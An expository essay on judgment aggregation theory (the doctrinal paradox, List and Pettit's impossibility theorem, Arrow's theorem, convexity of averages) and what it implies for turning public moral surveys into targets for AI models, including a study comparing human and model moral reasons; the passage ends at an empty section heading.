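The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager came across the problem while studying courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they complained that theories of judging treated it as solitary work, although appeal courts almost always decide as panels. They also distinguished between combining preferences and combining judgments. If three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf, the vote shows what they want, and none of them can be mistaken. If three stewards vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they are trying to find the right answer. Kornhauser and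 Sager thought courts were more like the stewards. They concluded that a court will treat like cases alike if each of its judges does, but that its decisions may not form a coherent body of law even if each judge's would.

In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager discussed what they called the "doctrinal paradox". In their standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, a second finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. A majority therefore accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The judges' votes have the same pattern as the three blocs' answers about the lie.

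Pettit (2001) argued in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the problem affects any group that bases its judgments on reasons, such as a promotions committee or a political party. He therefore replaced "doctrinal" with "discursive", and he preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice, not a strict paradox. Even a group that never agrees on its reasons will eventually run into the problem, because its past decisions have implications for new ones. Similarly, a developer who surveyed the public about *p* one year, *q* the next and *r* the year after could end up with contradictory targets without noticing, because each survey would look fine by itself.

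List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then treated the court case as one instance of a general problem. They proved that the problem affects majority voting and every other method that meets a few modest-looking conditions.

### How often majorities contradict each other

The contradiction about the lie arises because the majority for *p* and the majority for *q* are different groups. Blocs 1 and 2 accept *p*, blocs 1 and 3 accept *q*, and only bloc 1 accepts both. The majority answers are contradictory whenever most people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both. This can't happen if more than 75% accept each premise, because more than half must accept both.

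With smaller majorities, whether a contradiction arises depends on how people's answers are related. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) shows that a contradiction is almost certain in a large group if people's answers to the two premises are unrelated and each premise has between 50% and 71% support. For example, if 65% accept each premise, only about 42% accept both. But moral and factual beliefs may well be related. People who sympathise with the woman may be more likely both to believe that the man is dangerous and to excuse the lie. The two majorities then overlap more, and a contradiction is less likely.

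List also gives two estimates for large groups that assume nothing about what people actually think. If each person is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of answers to *p* and *q*, the majority answers contradict each other 25% of the time. Each premise wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. The conclusion almost always loses because only about a quarter of the people accept it. If instead every way of dividing the group among the four combinations is equally likely, the figure is 12.5%. List presents these numbers as a reason to take the problem seriously and doesn't claim they are the rate in real groups.

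Some historical cases look similar. In 1846 the House of Representatives debated giving the president $2 million for negotiations with Mexico. It could approve the money, approve it with a ban on slavery in any territory acquired, or do nothing. In the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of 172 members' preferences, which Brams and colleagues use, a majority preferred the money with the ban to the money without it (93 to 79), and a majority of about three to one preferred the money without the ban to doing nothing. But a majority also preferred doing nothing to the money with the ban (107 to 65). The majority preferences therefore formed a cycle, even though each member could rank the three options. The evidence is limited because the members never voted on these three pairs, so Riker had to infer most members' preferences.

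### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

A group whose majority answers contradict each other has to give up at least one of them. List describes two standard procedures. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion and takes no collective position on the premises.

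In the case of the lie, the premise-based procedure yields *p* and *q*, and therefore *r*, that the lie is permissible. This overrules the two thirds of respondents who think it isn't. The conclusion-based procedure follows their verdict but gives the group no position on whether the man is dangerous or on when lying is justified.

Pettit favours deciding by premises, because people should be able to challenge the decisions of those who have power over them. To do that, they need to know the reasons for a decision and be able to rely on the group to act on them. In one of his examples, the employees who own a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. A majority thinks the danger is serious, and a majority thinks the protection would work. Together, these two judgments are supposed to settle the matter, but a majority votes against paying for the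 protection. Arguing with this group about the danger or whether the protection works would be useless, because it already accepts both points.

Another argument for premises applies if the group's answers are to guide an AI system. Developers can't survey people about every situation that a model will encounter, so they need answers that carry over to new cases. The premise *q* applies to every lie that prevents serious harm, while the verdict on the woman's lie covers only that case.

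But deciding by premises can produce a result that everyone opposes. List and Pettit add a third condition to the story about the employees: the loss of pay has to be bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But two of the three accept each condition, so the premise-based procedure requires them to give it up. List describes the reverse case, in which every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, another for religious reasons and another for economic reasons. No reason has majority support, so the premise-based procedure leaves the habitat unprotected. This is a good argument for leaving reasons out of some decisions. People who disagree about religion or philosophy can often agree on what to do, and asking them to agree on why may only divide them.

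Pettit discusses a hard case of the same kind. A defendant deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges think the defendant deserves a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so voting on the grounds separately denies it. Pettit replies that the judges could treat this implausible result as a reason to revise one of their votes on the premises, or could agree to dismiss a ground only if they reject it unanimously. Either would give the defendant a retrial. But if judges revise a premise because its consequence seems wrong, the conclusion sometimes has priority, which weakens the case for always starting from premises.

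In *The Many as One* (2004), Kornhauser and Sager argue that people normally revise their moral judgments about cases to fit their principles, and also revise their principles to fit cases they feel sure about. In their example, a community splits into three equal groups over whether to ease restrictions on abortion. The first group opposes the change because it believes abortion takes a person's life. The second supports it for the sake of gender equality and the third for the sake of personal autonomy, but neither accepts the other's argument. Two thirds of the community therefore think the existing law is unjust, and they may be more certain of that than of the principle they would use to defend that judgment. Kornhauser and Sager see no reason why the less certain belief should override the more certain one.

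It may also be unclear which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit accept that no independent mark identifies them, and that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. In the example of the lie, someone could start from *p* and *q* and infer that the lie is permissible. Someone else could start from *p* and the rejection of *r*, and infer that preventing serious harm doesn't justify lying. A third person could start from *q* and the rejection of *r*, and infer that this lie doesn't prevent serious harm. Each of them changes one majority answer and ends up with the position of one of the three blocs. A developer who repairs the contradiction in any of these ways has therefore sided with one third of the respondents against the rest.

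If moral questions have right answers, the choice between procedures could depend on which one gives them more often. Kornhauser and Sager cite work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz showing that neither is always better. But the two procedures make different mistakes. Whenever a majority accepts both *p* and *q*, each also has a majority on its own, so the premise-based procedure permits the lie whenever the conclusion-based one does, and in some other cases too. It therefore wrongly forbids fewer lies but wrongly permits more. When any one ground is enough, as with the retrial, the conclusion-based procedure is more permissive. A developer mainly worried about a model helping with something wrong has some reason to prefer whichever procedure permits less.

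Kornhauser and Sager reject any general rule for choosing a procedure. In *The One and the Many*, they recommend that judges who face the problem discuss it openly and take a "metavote" on which procedure to use, weighing factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasoning behind it. Survey respondents usually have no such discussion, so the choice falls to whoever processes their answers. Two developers could then survey the same people with the same questions and train one model to accept the woman's lie and another to reject it. Surveys appealed partly because developers wouldn't have to settle moral questions themselves, but developers settle this one when they choose a procedure.

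### The same verdict for different reasons

A benchmark that records only verdicts avoids the contradiction by leaving out the premises, but those premises matter for new cases. The majority verdict on the woman's lie, "not permissible", comes from two blocs with different reasons. Bloc 2 objects to lying even when it prevents serious harm, and bloc 3 thinks the man is harmless. If he comes back with a gun and she tells the same lie, everyone agrees that it prevents serious harm, so bloc 3 joins bloc 1 in accepting it and the majority verdict becomes "permissible". A model that reasons like bloc 2 and one that reasons like bloc 3 score the same on the first case, but only the second model matches the majority when the man has a gun.

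Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons that people and models give for their moral judgments. They selected 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 in each of five areas: everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models). In the first three areas, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. For example, after judging an everyday action wrong, they had to select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

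The three larger models, which newer generations have since replaced, matched the human majority's verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.1%. With three annotators per item and two possible verdicts, this implies that the annotators split two to one on about 18% of the items, or roughly 90. Each of the five annotators was therefore in the minority about 18 times on average, so probably none of them would have agreed with all of the majority labels.

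Agreement about reasons was lower. Machidon and colleagues measured agreement on principles by dividing the number that both sides selected by the number that at least one side selected. A result of 1 means the selections were identical, and 0 means they had no principle in common. The last two rows of the table show how often pairs gave the same answer to single-answer questions.

| | People with each other | People with all seven models | Three larger models with each other |
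|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, duties and excuses | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlaps between people and models, 0.350 and 0.235, were only slightly lower than those between people, 0.420 and 0.265. The low overlap between people and models is therefore weak evidence that the models' moral reasons are unlike people's. The low overlap between people shows that human annotators often reach the same verdict for different reasons.

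The kinds of reasons the models preferred are better evidence. In the items about duties and excuses, someone gives an excuse for not doing something. The main reason for accepting or rejecting the excuse can be that the duty is impossible to fulfil, or that the excuse is irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. People chose "irrelevant" most often, 37.9% of the time. The larger models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time, at least 19 percentage points more often than people did. These models disagreed with the majority verdict on only about 10% of the items, so different verdicts are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

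In one item, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two annotators called it irrelevant, presumably because the toll applies to stolen cars too. All the models chose "morally wrong", which fits the theft better than the question about the toll. Promise-keeping was people's most common principle in this area, with 26.9% of all selections, but the models mentioned promises much less often.

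Part of the difference may come from how the models interpreted the categories, since Machidon and colleagues used only one set of instructions. The five annotators also had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so their reasons may not be typical of people elsewhere. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so we can't tell from these data how the models would judge new cases.

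These problems affect the comparison between individual models less, because all the models had the same instructions and the same annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority verdict almost equally often, on 88.9% and 88.7% of the items respectively. But Gemini's choice of reasons differed from the annotators' substantially more than Claude's did.

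## Impossibility theorems for combining judgments

List and Pettit's theorem covers far more than majority voting, so a developer may not be able to fix the contradictory majorities about the woman's lie by switching to another rule, such as requiring a two-thirds majority or giving experts more votes. Later theorems show that, for some sets of questions, any rule that settles each question separately either produces contradictions or lets one person decide everything.

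### Agendas, judgment sets and rules

An *agenda* is the set of propositions a group must judge, together with their negations. In the example of the lie, the propositions are *p* (this lie prevents serious harm), *q* (such lies are permissible) and *r* (this lie is permissible). Everyone agrees that *r* is true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true.

A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts. It is *consistent* if its propositions can all be true together, and *complete* if, for each proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. The person who accepts *p*, "not *q*" and "not *r*" has a complete and consistent judgment set. The majority's set, with *p*, *q* and "not *r*", is complete but inconsistent.

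An *aggregation rule* is a function *F* that turns the judgment sets of *n* people into one collective judgment set:

$$J = F(J_1, J_2, \ldots, J_n)$$

Majority voting on each proposition and dictatorship are both aggregation rules. A dictatorship always returns the same person's judgment set.

### List and Pettit's theorem

The theorem concerns four conditions that an aggregation rule might satisfy:

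- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of complete and consistent individual judgment sets.
- *Collective rationality*: the collective judgment set is always complete and consistent, and therefore contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from it.
- *Anonymity*: if people swap judgment sets with each other, the result stays the same.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

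No aggregation rule satisfies all four conditions when at least two people judge an agenda containing two basic propositions, their conjunction ("*p* and *q*") and the negations of all three. In the example of the lie, *r* takes the place of the conjunction.

The proof uses the three blocs. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people who accept a proposition can matter, so the rule must treat two propositions with equally many supporters the same way. In a group with one person from each bloc, two people accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not *r*", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "not *p*", "not *q*" and *r*, which is also a contradiction because *r* requires *p* and *q*.

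The argument also works for larger groups with an odd number of members. We can add people two at a time, one who accepts *p*, *q* and *r* and one who rejects all three, and each pair adds one supporter each to *p*, *q* and "not *r*". If the number is even, we can suppose that half the group accepts all three propositions and half rejects them. Then *r* and "not *r*" have equal support, and the rule must again accept both or neither.

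The argument also applies to rules other than majority voting. A rule that accepts whatever at least two thirds of people accept fails because it accepts *p*, *q* and "not *r*". A rule with a higher threshold fails because it leaves all three questions undecided. A rule that adopts the minority view on each question also fails. Allowing for people with inconsistent views, as real people often have, doesn't help, because the rule must still work when everyone is consistent.

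### Which agendas lead to dictatorship

Anonymity and systematicity are the obvious conditions to weaken, and *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews the results of weakening them. Pauly and van Hees (2006) dropped anonymity, so that a rule could give some people more say than others. They proved that the only rules left on the same agendas are dictatorships, so giving experts more votes does not solve the problem.

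Systematicity combines *independence* and *neutrality*. Independence means the collective judgment on each proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition. Neutrality means the rule treats all propositions alike. Neutrality is easier to give up, since a group may have good reasons to require more support for some propositions than for others.

For the woman's lie, giving up neutrality helps a little. Suppose the group accepts each of *p*, *q* and *r* only if everyone does, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always consistent, because everyone accepts *r* exactly when everyone accepts both *p* and *q*. But each person can then veto any of the three, and the group ends up with "no" to all of them, a set of answers that no bloc believes. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) identifies exactly which agendas allow a group to avoid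 both such vetoes and dictators.

How much trouble an agenda causes depends on how its propositions are connected:

| Connections | Example | Rules that settle each question separately |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only between pairs | Whether chastity is a virtue, whether cruelty is wrong | Majority voting is always consistent |
| Three or more propositions that conflict only when taken together | The woman's lie | Only dictatorships if the rule is neutral, otherwise some others |
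| Chains of implication from every proposition to every other | Ranking three responses | Only dictatorships, even without neutrality |

If propositions conflict only in pairs, majority voting gives consistent results, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to accept both conflicting propositions. Majority voting can give inconsistent results with sets like *p*, *q* and "not *r*", which can't all be true although any two of them can. Nehring and Puppe proved that on any agenda with such a set, a rule that meets universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity must be a dictatorship if it is also *monotonic*, meaning that extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

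Dropping monotonicity allows few additional rules. It allows "inverse dictatorships", in which the group always believes the opposite of what one person believes. On agendas where every connection has the form "if and only if", it also allows a group with an odd number of members to consistently accept whatever an odd number of them accept. Under this rule, however, an accepted proposition is rejected if one more member supports it.

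The results in the last row of the table require independence but not neutrality. They also require *unanimity preservation*, which means that if everyone has the same judgment set, the group adopts it. Nehring and Puppe proved that dictatorships are the only monotonic rules that remain. Dokow and Holzman proved the same without monotonicity, except for the "if and only if" agendas, and Dietrich and List independently proved that dictatorship is unavoidable for the same agendas. Wherever the chains are incomplete, some rule other than dictatorship satisfies the requirements. The chains are incomplete in the example of the lie because one can infer only other negations from "not *p*", so no chain leads back to *p*.

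Even a narrow set of topics can produce an impossibility. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) proves one for an agenda built from a single basic proposition by repeatedly applying one modal operator, such as "necessarily".

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

Rankings have the complete chains that the lie lacks. Suppose that a user tells a chatbot in confidence that she is looking for another job. Later a colleague who shares the chatbot asks it whether she is. The chatbot can refuse to answer, reveal the secret or lie, and a refusal would give nothing away. People rank these responses in three different ways:

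| Ranking, best first | Refusing beats revealing | Revealing beats lying | Refusing beats lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, reveal, lie (40%) | yes | yes | yes |
| Reveal, lie, refuse (35%) | no | yes | no |
| Lie, refuse, reveal (25%) | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (65%) | yes (75%) | no (60%) |

Each ranking makes sense. The 40% most want the chatbot to avoid lying, the 35% refusing, and the 25% revealing. But different majorities prefer refusing to revealing, revealing to lying, and lying to refusing, so whatever the chatbot does, most people would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem affects much more than majority voting.

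Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derived Arrow's result from the theorem about independence. They treated each comparison, such as "refusing beats revealing", as a proposition, and counted a judgment set as consistent only if the comparisons form a ranking. The chains then run from every comparison to every other, even to its own negation:

- If refusing beats revealing, and revealing beats lying, then refusing beats lying.
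- If refusing beats lying, and revealing beats refusing, then revealing beats lying.
- If revealing beats lying, and lying beats refusing, then revealing beats refusing.

Each line adds a different assumption to the previous line's conclusion, so the chain leads from "refusing beats revealing" to "revealing beats refusing".

These chains produce a dictator. A set of people is *winning* on a comparison if the group accepts the comparison whenever everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose a set wins on "refusing beats revealing", and everyone thinks revealing beats lying, but only its members think refusing beats either. The group accepts that refusing beats revealing and, by unanimity, that revealing beats lying. It must then accept that refusing beats lying, although only the winning set agrees. By independence, people's views on other comparisons can't affect this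 result, so the set wins on "refusing beats lying" too. Repeating the argument along the chains shows that the set wins on every comparison.

Next, take any two winning sets and suppose people have the rankings in the table. People in both sets rank the options refuse, reveal, lie. People only in the first set rank them lie, refuse, reveal. Everyone else ranks them reveal, lie, refuse. The group accepts "refusing beats revealing" because everyone in the first set does. It also accepts "revealing beats lying" because everyone in the second set does, as long as extra support never makes the group reject a judgment. The group must therefore accept "refusing beats lying". Only the people in both sets accept this, so the overlap of two winning sets is itself a winning set.

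The whole group wins because of unanimity. We then separate one member from the rest. The group has to accept either a comparison or its negation, so either that member wins alone or everyone else does. If everyone else wins, we separate another member. If neither member wins alone, the remaining people win by the overlap argument. Repeating this always ends with one person who wins against all the others.

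When people rank three or more options without ties, Arrow's theorem implies that a rule for combining their rankings must be a dictatorship if it handles every combination of rankings, always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, and compares each pair of options using only people's views of that pair.

### Which conditions a questionnaire meets

A developer who turns a yes-or-no survey into a target by taking the majority answer to each item automatically satisfies most of the conditions. The survey meets universal domain because researchers don't reject a completed questionnaire because of the combination of answers it contains. It meets anonymity if every respondent counts equally. Pollsters often give more weight to people from groups underrepresented in a sample. Strictly speaking, this violates anonymity, but the dictatorship theorems also cover unequal weights.

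Counting the answers to each item separately satisfies independence, and using the same threshold for every item satisfies neutrality. A developer might deliberately depart from neutrality, for example by requiring 80% support before a model may help with something dangerous. The target is complete if every item gets a label. If the items are connected, consistency is then the only condition the procedure cannot guarantee.

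Most items on a moral questionnaire aren't logically linked. Somebody can think that chastity is an important virtue and also that people should be loyal to their country, or accept either one without the other. When items are unlinked, every combination of answers is coherent, including the combination of majority answers. The theorems are therefore no objection to a target made only of general attitudes, however few people hold all of them together.

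The connections appear when a model has to act. Someone can say in a survey that honesty, keeping secrets and answering people's questions all matter. When the colleague asks about the job search, the chatbot can do any two of these but not all three. It can refuse to answer, answer honestly and reveal the secret, or keep the secret by lying.

The same three blocs now disagree about what the chatbot is required to do:

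| Preferred response | Be honest | Keep the secret | Answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (40%) | yes | yes | no |
| Reveal (35%) | yes | no | yes |
| Lie (25%) | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (75%) | yes (65%) | yes (60%) |

Each requirement has majority support, but no response meets them all, so a benchmark could mark the chatbot wrong whatever it did. A survey with only general questions about honesty, secrets and helpfulness would not have revealed the problem, because the answers conflict only when applied to a specific situation.

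Questions are logically connected from the start when a questionnaire links general principles to particular cases, like the three questions about the woman's lie, or asks which of several values should come first. If a developer wants a model to rank care, loyalty and authority for cases where they conflict, and takes a majority vote on each pair, the results may form a cycle, with care ranked above loyalty, loyalty above authority, and authority above care.

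Replacing yes-or-no judgments with numbers doesn't automatically help. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. They all agree that GDP is output per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
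|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

The median output times the median workforce is 2,756 billion, which isn't the median GDP, and the product of the averages is 3,090 billion, which isn't the average GDP. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities are connected in this way, no rule can satisfy all six of their conditions. These are universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity, independence, equal treatment of any two competing sets of estimates, and a requirement that the result stay the same if somebody switches to it. Averaging violates the last condition, because the average changes when somebody switches to it, so the theorem doesn't rule out averaging in general. Whether averages are consistent with each other depends on how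 the quantities are connected, and they generally aren't when the connection is multiplication.

### Escaping by restricting disagreement

Universal domain requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of opinion, but a real population may not be that diverse. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that majority voting always produces consistent judgments under a condition he called *unidimensional alignment*. The condition holds if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. In an odd-numbered group, the majority's judgments are then consistent because they match those of the person in the middle, whose own judgments are consistent.

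In the job search example, no such line exists if all three blocs have members. The people who would lie are the only ones who reject honesty, so they have to stand at one end. For the same reason, those who would reveal the secret and those who would refuse each need an end too, but a line has only two. If one bloc disappeared, the other two could line up, and the larger one would win.

Majority judgments are consistent whenever at least one proposition in every conflicting set fails to win a majority, which can happen without alignment. If 55% of people wanted the chatbot to refuse, only 45% would require an answer, and the majority position would be consistent even with all three blocs present.

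List suggests that some groups are naturally similar enough to avoid contradictions, and that discussion may make other groups more similar. Neither is a safe assumption about a moral survey of the public. Respondents don't discuss the questions, and Broockman's surveys of American policy opinions found that people's general ideology barely predicted their answers on particular issues. A developer could exclude respondents until the rest were similar enough to avoid contradictions, but the target would then represent only those who remained.

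### Escaping by leaving questions open

If the group doesn't have to answer every question, it can avoid contradictions by accepting only propositions supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members, where *k* is the size of the largest set of propositions that conflict only when taken together. If the group accepted all the propositions in such a set, at least one member would have to hold all of them, which no consistent person can do. For the chatbot, *k* is 3, so each requirement needs the support of more than two thirds of the group.

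Only honesty, with 75%, passes this test. The chatbot may not lie, but the survey doesn't settle whether it should refuse or reveal the secret. A committee could postpone the decision, but a chatbot that says nothing has in effect refused. The developer could treat every requirement that fails the test as optional. That position is complete and consistent, but it lets a third of the respondents cancel any requirement.

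An intermediate option is to allow gaps but require the group to accept whatever follows from its other judgments. This is nearly as restrictive as requiring completeness. List reports that on the agendas where completeness would lead to dictatorship, the remaining rules are *oligarchies*, in which a fixed set of people decides and the group accepts only what all of them accept. If everyone must have an equal say, the oligarchy must include everyone, so the group has no view on anything that even one respondent disputes.

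### Escaping by priority or by distance

List considers independence the most promising condition to give up. It seems odd to ignore people's views on *p* and *q* when deciding on *r*, since *p* and *q* are the reasons for *r*. A premise-based procedure takes these views into account. It generalises to a *sequential priority rule*, under which the group considers the propositions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each one unless earlier decisions settle it.

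In the chatbot example, the same survey gives three different results depending on the order in which the propositions are decided. If honesty and secrecy come first, the chatbot refuses to answer. If honesty and answering come first, it reveals the secret. If secrecy and answering come first, it lies. Deciding propositions in a fixed order makes sense when people agree about which are more fundamental, as with a constitution and ordinary laws, but otherwise it lets whoever sets the order choose the outcome.

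A *distance-based rule* needs no order. It looks for the consistent position that disagrees with people as little as possible:

$$F(J_1,\ldots,J_n) = \underset{J \text{ consistent and complete}}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(J, J_i)$$

Here *d* is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two judgment sets differ. The calculation for 100 people, divided as before, is as follows.

| Position | Disagree on honesty | Disagree on the secret | Disagree on answering | Total |
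|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 25 | 35 | 60 | 120 |
| Reveal | 25 | 65 | 40 | 130 |
| Lie | 75 | 35 | 40 | 150 |

Refusing wins because it has the lowest total of any consistent position. The positions that impose only one requirement, or none, have totals of 150 or more. Accepting all three requirements would have a total of only 100, but it is inconsistent. The argument for the issue-by-issue majority is that it agrees with the most individual answers, and the rule applies that argument only to positions someone could consistently hold. Here it drops the requirement with the smallest majority.

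A distance-based rule is probably the fairest of these escapes when nobody can say which propositions are more basic. But the result depends on how many questions the survey asks about each issue. If it includes two differently worded questions about whether the chatbot should answer, and people answer both the same way, the total distance rises to 180 for refusing and 170 for revealing, so revealing the secret now wins even though nobody has changed their mind.

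People can also manipulate the result. Suppose six of the 25 people who want the chatbot to lie care mainly that it answers, so they pretend not to care about secrecy. Support for keeping the secret falls from 65 to 59, just below the 60 for answering, so the rule drops secrecy and requires an answer, even though nobody has changed their stated view on answering.

Dietrich and List prove that any rule with universal domain that violates independence can be manipulated. They add that whether people do manipulate it depends on how much they know about others' answers and how much they care about being truthful. Respondents to an ordinary psychology questionnaire have little reason to misrepresent their views, but that could change if a company announced that a public survey would determine how its model behaves.

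List and Pettit also consider giving one person authority to decide only when the votes lead to a contradiction, possibly with a right of appeal. A developer who notices contradictory labels and corrects them by hand already has this role. The developer has much less power than a dictator, but has it exactly where the public is divided.

### How often contradictions arise

The theorems show that no rule of a certain kind avoids contradictions in every possible case, but they don't show how often majority voting produces one. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates this for two premises and a conclusion that requires both, as in the example of the lie. The calculation assumes that each person independently has a fixed chance of holding each combination of views. The table shows the probability that the majority answers contradict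 each other.

| Chance of accepting both premises, only *p*, only *q*, neither | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 26%, 25%, 25%, 24% | 10% | 24% | 34% | 61% |
| 24%, 27%, 25%, 24% | 10% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 55%, 20%, 20%, 5% | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

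The second and third rows are almost identical, yet as the group grows, the probability of a contradiction approaches 100% in the second and zero in the third. In the second row, each premise has 51% support but only 26% of people accept both, so a very large group will almost certainly contradict itself. In the third, *q* has only 49% support, so a very large group will almost certainly reject it and avoid the contradiction. The familiar figure of 25% applies only when opinion is perfectly balanced. In a large survey, whether a contradiction arises depends mostly on the share of people who hold each combination of views.

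Adding premises makes contradictions more likely if people's answers to them are unrelated. With two equally popular premises, a large group needs 71% support for each to avoid a contradiction. This threshold rises to 79% for three premises, 87% for five and 93% for ten, because for *k* premises it is the *k*th root of one half. A model's decision may easily depend on five moral and factual assumptions, although people's answers to them are probably not entirely unrelated.

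Random models of how people rank options are a poor guide to real opinion. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if at least three people rank a chatbot's possible responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle somewhere among them approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. Cycles seem to be rare in actual elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and in all but two, one candidate beat every other in pairwise comparisons. Only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had such a winner. Some of the others may have had ties instead of cycles, and a poll with a winner can still have a cycle among the losing options.

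Contradictions between premises and conclusions can be common even when cycles in elections are rare. List points out that if voters lean even slightly towards one of three candidates, cycles tend to disappear as the electorate grows. But if people lean slightly towards accepting each of two premises, contradictions tend to become more common as the group grows, because a majority accepts each premise while most people still reject the conclusion.

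*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) attributes the scarcity of direct evidence to a lack of datasets, since the classic examples come from courts and other settings where decisions are infrequent and confidential. List's best real example is the Californian vote on three environmental bonds, in which few voters had chosen the winning combination. The ballot didn't ask whether voters accepted that combination as a whole. If it had, most would presumably have said no, contradicting the three separate results. Designers of a moral survey could easily ask about both the premises and the conclusion, then count the contradictions directly.

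## When averaging graded judgments stays coherent

Averaging graded answers, such as how confident people are or how bad they think something is, can avoid the contradiction about the woman's lie. But averages of numbers can also be inconsistent, as with the three experts' GDP estimates. A geometric test distinguishes the cases where averages stay consistent from those where they don't.

### The convexity test

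Think of a person's answers as a point in space, with one coordinate for each question. A property such as coherence then corresponds to a set *K* of points, namely those that have the property. The set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points never leaves it:

$$x, y \in K \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le \lambda \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda x + (1-\lambda)y \in K$$

A weighted average of two people's answers falls on the line segment between them, so if both answers are in a convex set *K*, the average is too. A third person's answers can then be averaged with that result, and so on for any number of people. If *K* is not convex, two people can have answers in *K* whose weighted average falls outside it. So averaging preserves a property for every group and choice of weights exactly when the set of points with that property is convex.

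Requirements that set limits on scores, or on sums and differences of scores, produce convex sets. For example, if everyone scores higher on fairness than on purity, so does the average profile. Either-or requirements usually don't produce convex sets. Suppose everyone has one overriding moral concern, with half the population scoring 5 on care and 0 on purity and the other half the reverse. The average profile scores 2.5 on both, so it has no overriding concern.

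Averaging can also break rules that involve multiplication or squaring. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle because 3² + 4² = 5², and so does one with sides of 4, 3 and 5. Averaging the corresponding sides gives 3.5, 3.5 and 5. But 3.5² + 3.5² is 24.5 and 5² is 25, so the average triangle has no right angle. Passing the test guarantees that a rule survives averaging, but a rule that fails it can still survive in some cases. For example, averaging a 3-4-5 triangle with a 6-8-10 triangle gives another right triangle because the two have the same shape.

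Cournot used right triangles to argue that Quetelet's average man might not have a possible body. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, English translation 2013), he observed that the mean side lengths of a set of different right triangles generally don't form a right triangle. He expected the same problem with the average dimensions of an animal's organs, and called the *homme moyen* "simply impossible", but in the same sentence he retreated to the weaker claim that nothing so far gave reason to think such a man possible. His argument supports only the weaker claim, because the average dimensions of actual human bodies could still fit together even though nothing guarantees it.

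Cournot also noticed that the mean angles of triangles still add up to 180 degrees. The two triangles above have angles of about 37, 53 and 90 degrees, in different orders, and these average to 45, 45 and 90. Averaging the angles therefore gives a right triangle, but averaging the sides does not. So whether an average is coherent can depend on which measurements we average.

### Averaging the three blocs

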